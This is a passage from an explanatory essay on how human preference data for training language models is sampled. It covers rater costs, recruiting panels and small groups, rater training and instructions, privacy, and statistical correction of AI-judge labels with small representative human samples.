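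Outsiders know little about the people who supply preference data for current models. Lambert calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and notes that no open model comes with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The mix of human and AI judgments used to train the latest models is also unknown. Companies keep their human data secret because they see it as an advantage over competitors, and vendors' standard contracts often prohibit publishing it.

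Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, argue that the organization building an application must answer for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter describe a similar practice in polling, an AAPOR programme whose members disclose how they recruit and weight respondents. Participating firms have had better polling records than others, perhaps because careful firms are more willing to disclose their methods. An AI developer could likewise publish its raters' ages, countries and workloads without releasing any of their comparisons.

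### What each source costs

Kirk and colleagues paid PRISM's participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. That is £10.50 per person, £15,750 for all 1,500 participants and 58p per comparison, before Prolific's fees. HUMAINE paid the same hourly rate, and *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* gives a median time of about 15 minutes, or £2.25 per completed task. About 24,000 conversations would therefore have cost £54,000.

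To make the costs comparable, the table assumes that 1,000 people each spend 15 minutes making ten comparisons of short answers and that a pound is worth $1.30.

| Source | Rate | Cost of 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI judge | Under $0.01 per comparison | Under $100 |
| Crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023) | $7.02–9.09 an hour | $1,800–2,300 |
| Prolific, at the PRISM and HUMAINE rate | $11.70 an hour | $2,900 |
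| Raters for Community Alignment | $28–90 an hour | $7,000–22,500 |
| Human preference data, by Lambert's estimate | $1 to over $10 per comparison | $10,000 to over $100,000 |
| Probability panel | $50 per interview (assumed) | $50,000 |

The three hourly rates cover only raters' pay, so platform fees and vendors' margins would be extra. The panel price is an illustrative assumption, not a published rate.

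Price alone doesn't explain why developers seldom balance their rater pools. PRISM spent about $20,500 on participants, or 4% of the price of one of the smaller vendor contracts. Even a probability panel would match Lambert's range of $1 to $10 per comparison if it charged $10 to $100 for an interview with ten comparisons. But the highest vendor prices are probably for harder work, such as checking a long piece of code.

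A low price per interview can also be poor value. In the Pew comparison by Mercer and Lau, opt-in samples had an average error of 5.8 points and probability panels 2.6. Suppose these are fixed biases, opinion is evenly split and weighting doubles the variance. Using the Prolific and panel prices above, estimating support for one answer would cost:

| Typical total error | Opt-in sample | Probability panel |
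|---:|---:|---:|
| 7 points | $950 | $5,900 |
| 4 points | Not achievable | $27,000 |

When a rough answer is enough, the opt-in sample costs about a sixth as much, but adding more opt-in raters would never reduce the error to 4 points. The bias could be smaller for preference comparisons because they have no "yes" option.

### The cost of finding a small group

Finding 385 people from a group that makes up 2% of the population means screening about 19,250 people. At £9 an hour, a one-minute screening question would cost £2,890, while the 15-minute task would cost £870. Screening would therefore raise the cost per rater from £2.25 to £9.75. It also attracts impostors. If 1% of people outside the group falsely claim to belong to it, they will make up a third of those who qualify.

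A standing panel avoids most of this cost because it already knows its members' characteristics. If 2% of the 70,000 people AmeriSpeak can invite belong to the group, it can invite 1,400 of them. At the panel's usual participation rates, between 560 and 980 would take part, enough for a 5-point margin of error before any loss from weighting. To find 385 members of the group from scratch, researchers would have to contact about 175,000 addresses, assuming 11% of addresses join and one person takes part from each.

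Even a large panel can't supply enough people from every group. A group that makes up 0.2% of the population would have about 140 AmeriSpeak members, of whom 56 to 98 would take part.

### Speed, training and expertise

Developers get the most useful comparisons from answers written by a recent version of the model they are training. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks and collected new comparisons each time. Lambert notes that Meta collected data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. If a panel survey took six weeks to arrange and complete, its respondents might be judging answers the model no longer gave. A delay matters less for evaluating a finished model.

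Long-term raters also spread the cost of training over more work. Suppose raters need two hours of instruction and each comparison takes a minute and a half. Instruction would take eight times as long as the work for a panel member who makes ten comparisons, but would add less than 2% to the working time of an InstructGPT contractor who makes 5,000.

*BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset of safety judgments and preferences, shows how much training some tasks need. The project employed 70 full-time crowdworkers, and the research and annotation teams discussed difficult cases almost daily for part of the project. The crowdworkers' agreement rate in quality checks rose from 60–70% to 88–92% over two months. An ordinary panel survey could not provide that much training.

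Some judgments need knowledge that most people lack. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to check many facts, and the workers often preferred answers containing web links that didn't work. Even a perfectly representative sample of the public would probably make similar mistakes, so a developer who wants to know whether an answer is correct should pay for specialists.

### Rules, opinions and personal data

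Developers often give raters a rule to apply instead of asking for their own opinions. In BeaverTails, quality checkers accepted a batch only if they agreed with at least 90% of the judgments they inspected. Recruiting a cross-section of the public for this work would make little sense, because the checkers would count sincere disagreement as error.

Instructions can also change which answer the same rater chooses. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to put helpfulness first when labeling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A rater comparing a refusal with a helpful but dangerous answer could choose the dangerous answer in training and the refusal in evaluation, without changing their views.

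Detailed guidelines therefore reduce the need for a representative sample by moving the choice of values from the raters to the people who write the rules. Selection bias matters much more in projects that leave more of this choice to raters. Bai and colleagues largely let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, and Kirk and colleagues gave PRISM's participants no definition of a good answer.

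To measure or correct selection bias, developers have to collect personal details about raters, which creates legal and ethical obligations. *Resolving the Human Subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (2022) argues that crowdworkers are research subjects when researchers collect data about them and analyse it to learn about people more generally. Linking preferences to age or religion to study a population would fit that description. PRISM's researchers obtained ethics approval and informed consent, replaced names with codes and let people decline any demographic question. European data protection law places special restrictions on information about ethnicity, religion and political opinions.

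An anonymous survey, like the one for InstructGPT's contractors, reduces the burden. The developer can use it to describe the group, but can't weight individual comparisons without knowing who made them. A vendor or panel that already holds the information could instead attach a weight to each comparison without sending the developer any personal details.

### The case for convenience samples

Convenience samples are easiest to defend when one answer is much better than another. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons. If sampling bias had inflated that figure by 9 points, about as much as in the age example, the true figure would still be 76%.

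Ouyang and colleagues also tested whether their results depended on the particular raters. They hired a second group from the same suppliers, without the screening test, and these raters also strongly preferred InstructGPT. They also divided their raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by raters in the training groups and 69.6% of those made by raters in the group left out. The models could not have done much better, since the trained raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

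A reward model is trained to predict choices, and almost any group of careful raters can provide the data it needs to score a clear, relevant answer above a confused one. Raters don't always have to report their own preferences, either. Ouyang and colleagues asked them to infer what the prompt's writer wanted, much as the early crop reporters described their neighbours' farms as well as their own.

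Spending more on sampling also leaves less for instructing participants and checking their work, which may do more to improve data on ordinary prompts. Participants in HUMAINE, who chose their own topics, declared a tie on trust, ethics and safety in 65% of comparisons. A better sample would reveal little about safety preferences if people had so little reason to prefer one answer over the other.

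These arguments are strong, but both groups of raters in the InstructGPT tests came from Upwork and Scale AI, so the tests can't show whether people who never do such work have the same preferences. Aiming for prediction doesn't remove this problem, because a model can accurately predict the choices of people who don't represent the target population. Bai and colleagues make a similar point when they say that their reward model's scores should predict the choices of people who are "well-represented by our crowdworker distribution".

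The strength of the defence therefore depends on the question:

- **A coding answer.** Automatic tests can check whether a program works, and the raters' backgrounds don't affect the result. But suppose two programs both work, and one comes with a longer explanation. If 70% of professionals and 20% of beginners prefer the shorter answer, a pool of professionals would favour it. Among users who are half beginners and half professionals, only 45% would.
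- **A medical answer.** For the earlier question about blood-pressure tablets, doctors can judge which answers are safe, but not how much detail or reassurance patients want. A developer could ask doctors to reject unsafe answers, then ask a sample of patients to choose among the rest. Health was the most common subject in HUMAINE, at 12.9% of conversations, so this extra step could be worth its cost.
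- **A political answer.** Suppose two accurate answers about voter identification laws emphasize different arguments, and 70% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans prefer answer A. In a population with equal numbers of each, 45% prefer A. In a pool with three Democrats for every Republican, 57.5% do. Asking raters to choose the more balanced answer might reduce the gap, but people's politics can also affect what they consider balanced.

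Convenience samples are adequate for many coding tasks and for comparisons where one answer is much better than the other. They are least reliable when both answers are acceptable and people's values determine which one they prefer. A developer could save money by drawing representative samples only in those cases.

### Correcting AI labels with a human sample

Another way to save money is to have an AI judge label most comparisons and use a small human sample to correct the judge's bias. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data have high noise and low bias, and AI data the reverse. But human data have low bias only if the raters resemble the target population, so the small sample has to be representative.

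*PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that prediction-powered inference, a recent method for combining machine predictions with a few reliable labels, estimates an average with the same formula as a survey estimator from 1976. Suppose an AI judge prefers answer A in 60% of 100,000 comparisons. In a random sample of 1,000, people prefer A in 47% and the judge in 60%. The judge is 13 points too high in the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 100,000 is 60 − 13 = 47%.

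*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) notes that survey researchers mostly used such methods for averages and totals, while the newer work extends them to other quantities. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the correction to the DPO loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell_j(\text{AI}) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w_i\left[\ell_i(\text{AI})-\ell_i(\text{human})\right]$$

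The first term is the average loss on $N$ comparisons that the AI judge labels. The judge also labels the $n$ comparisons that people judged, and the bracket measures how much the loss changes when the judge's label replaces the human one. The weight $w_i$ adjusts for any difference between the models that wrote the two sets of answers. Subtracting the second term removes the judge's average bias from the loss.

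The value of the AI labels depends on how often the judge agrees with people. The table shows the standard error with 1,000 human labels and a very large number of AI labels, when people's preferences are evenly split and the judge also picks each answer half the time.

| Agreement between judge and people | Full correction (points) | Best use of the AI labels (points) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 67% | 1.8 | 1.5 |
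| 80% | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 90% | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Without any AI labels, the standard error would be 1.6 points. A judge that agrees with people only 67% of the time therefore makes the estimate less precise if the developer gives its labels full weight. Reducing their weight with the adjustable $\lambda$ from the previous section avoids this loss but adds little precision. At 90% agreement, 1,000 human labels combined with the judge's labels give about the same precision as 2,800 human labels alone.

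Xia and colleagues tested their method on film reviews, summaries and dialogue. They deliberately biased the AI judges, for example towards longer summaries, so that the judges agreed with the target labels only 63–67% of the time. They compared the corrected loss with ordinary DPO on the same mixture of labels, with target labels for 20% of the data. The figures are win rates against a standard set of answers.

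| Task | Mixed labels | Corrected | All target labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Film reviews | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% |
| Summaries | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% |
| Dialogue | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% |

The correction closed between 29% and 55% of the gap between using mixed labels and using only target labels. When only 5% of the data had target labels, it raised the win rate for summaries from 67.1% to 69.5%, but there was almost no improvement when measured by a second AI evaluator that was not used in training.

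The experiment is weaker evidence about people than it appears, because Claude Haiku 5.5 both supplied the target labels for summaries and dialogue and judged the win rates in the table for those tasks. The main results also leave out a model trained only on the 20% of the data that had target labels, so it is unclear how much the biased AI labels helped, especially given their low agreement with the target.

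The possible savings are still large. The summary experiment used 14,764 prompts, so labelling 20% of them would take about 295 panel members making ten comparisons each. At the assumed $50 per interview, this would cost about $15,000, compared with $74,000 for having panel members label every prompt. The AI labels for the other prompts would cost under $120. But Xia and colleagues assume that human comparisons are independent, and ten judgments from one person are not, so a real study would need more people to reach the same precision.

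The developer also has to choose which comparisons people judge. Lambert describes research in which humans judge the difficult cases and AI judges the rest. Suppose 20% of comparisons are difficult, and the AI judge is wrong on 40% of those and 5% of the others. Its overall error rate is 12%, but a developer who checked only the difficult cases would measure 40%. With survey sampling, the developer can select difficult cases more often but still give every comparison a known chance of selection. Weighting each human label by the inverse of that chance then corrects the estimate of the overall error rate.

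A correction that is accurate overall can still fail for a small group. Mozer warns about predictions that are less accurate for some groups than for others. If an AI judge is unbiased for 98% of people but overstates support for an answer by 20 points among the other 2%, its overall bias is only 0.4 points. Removing that overall bias would still leave the small group's estimate almost 20 points too high. To correct that estimate, the developer would need enough human raters from the group.
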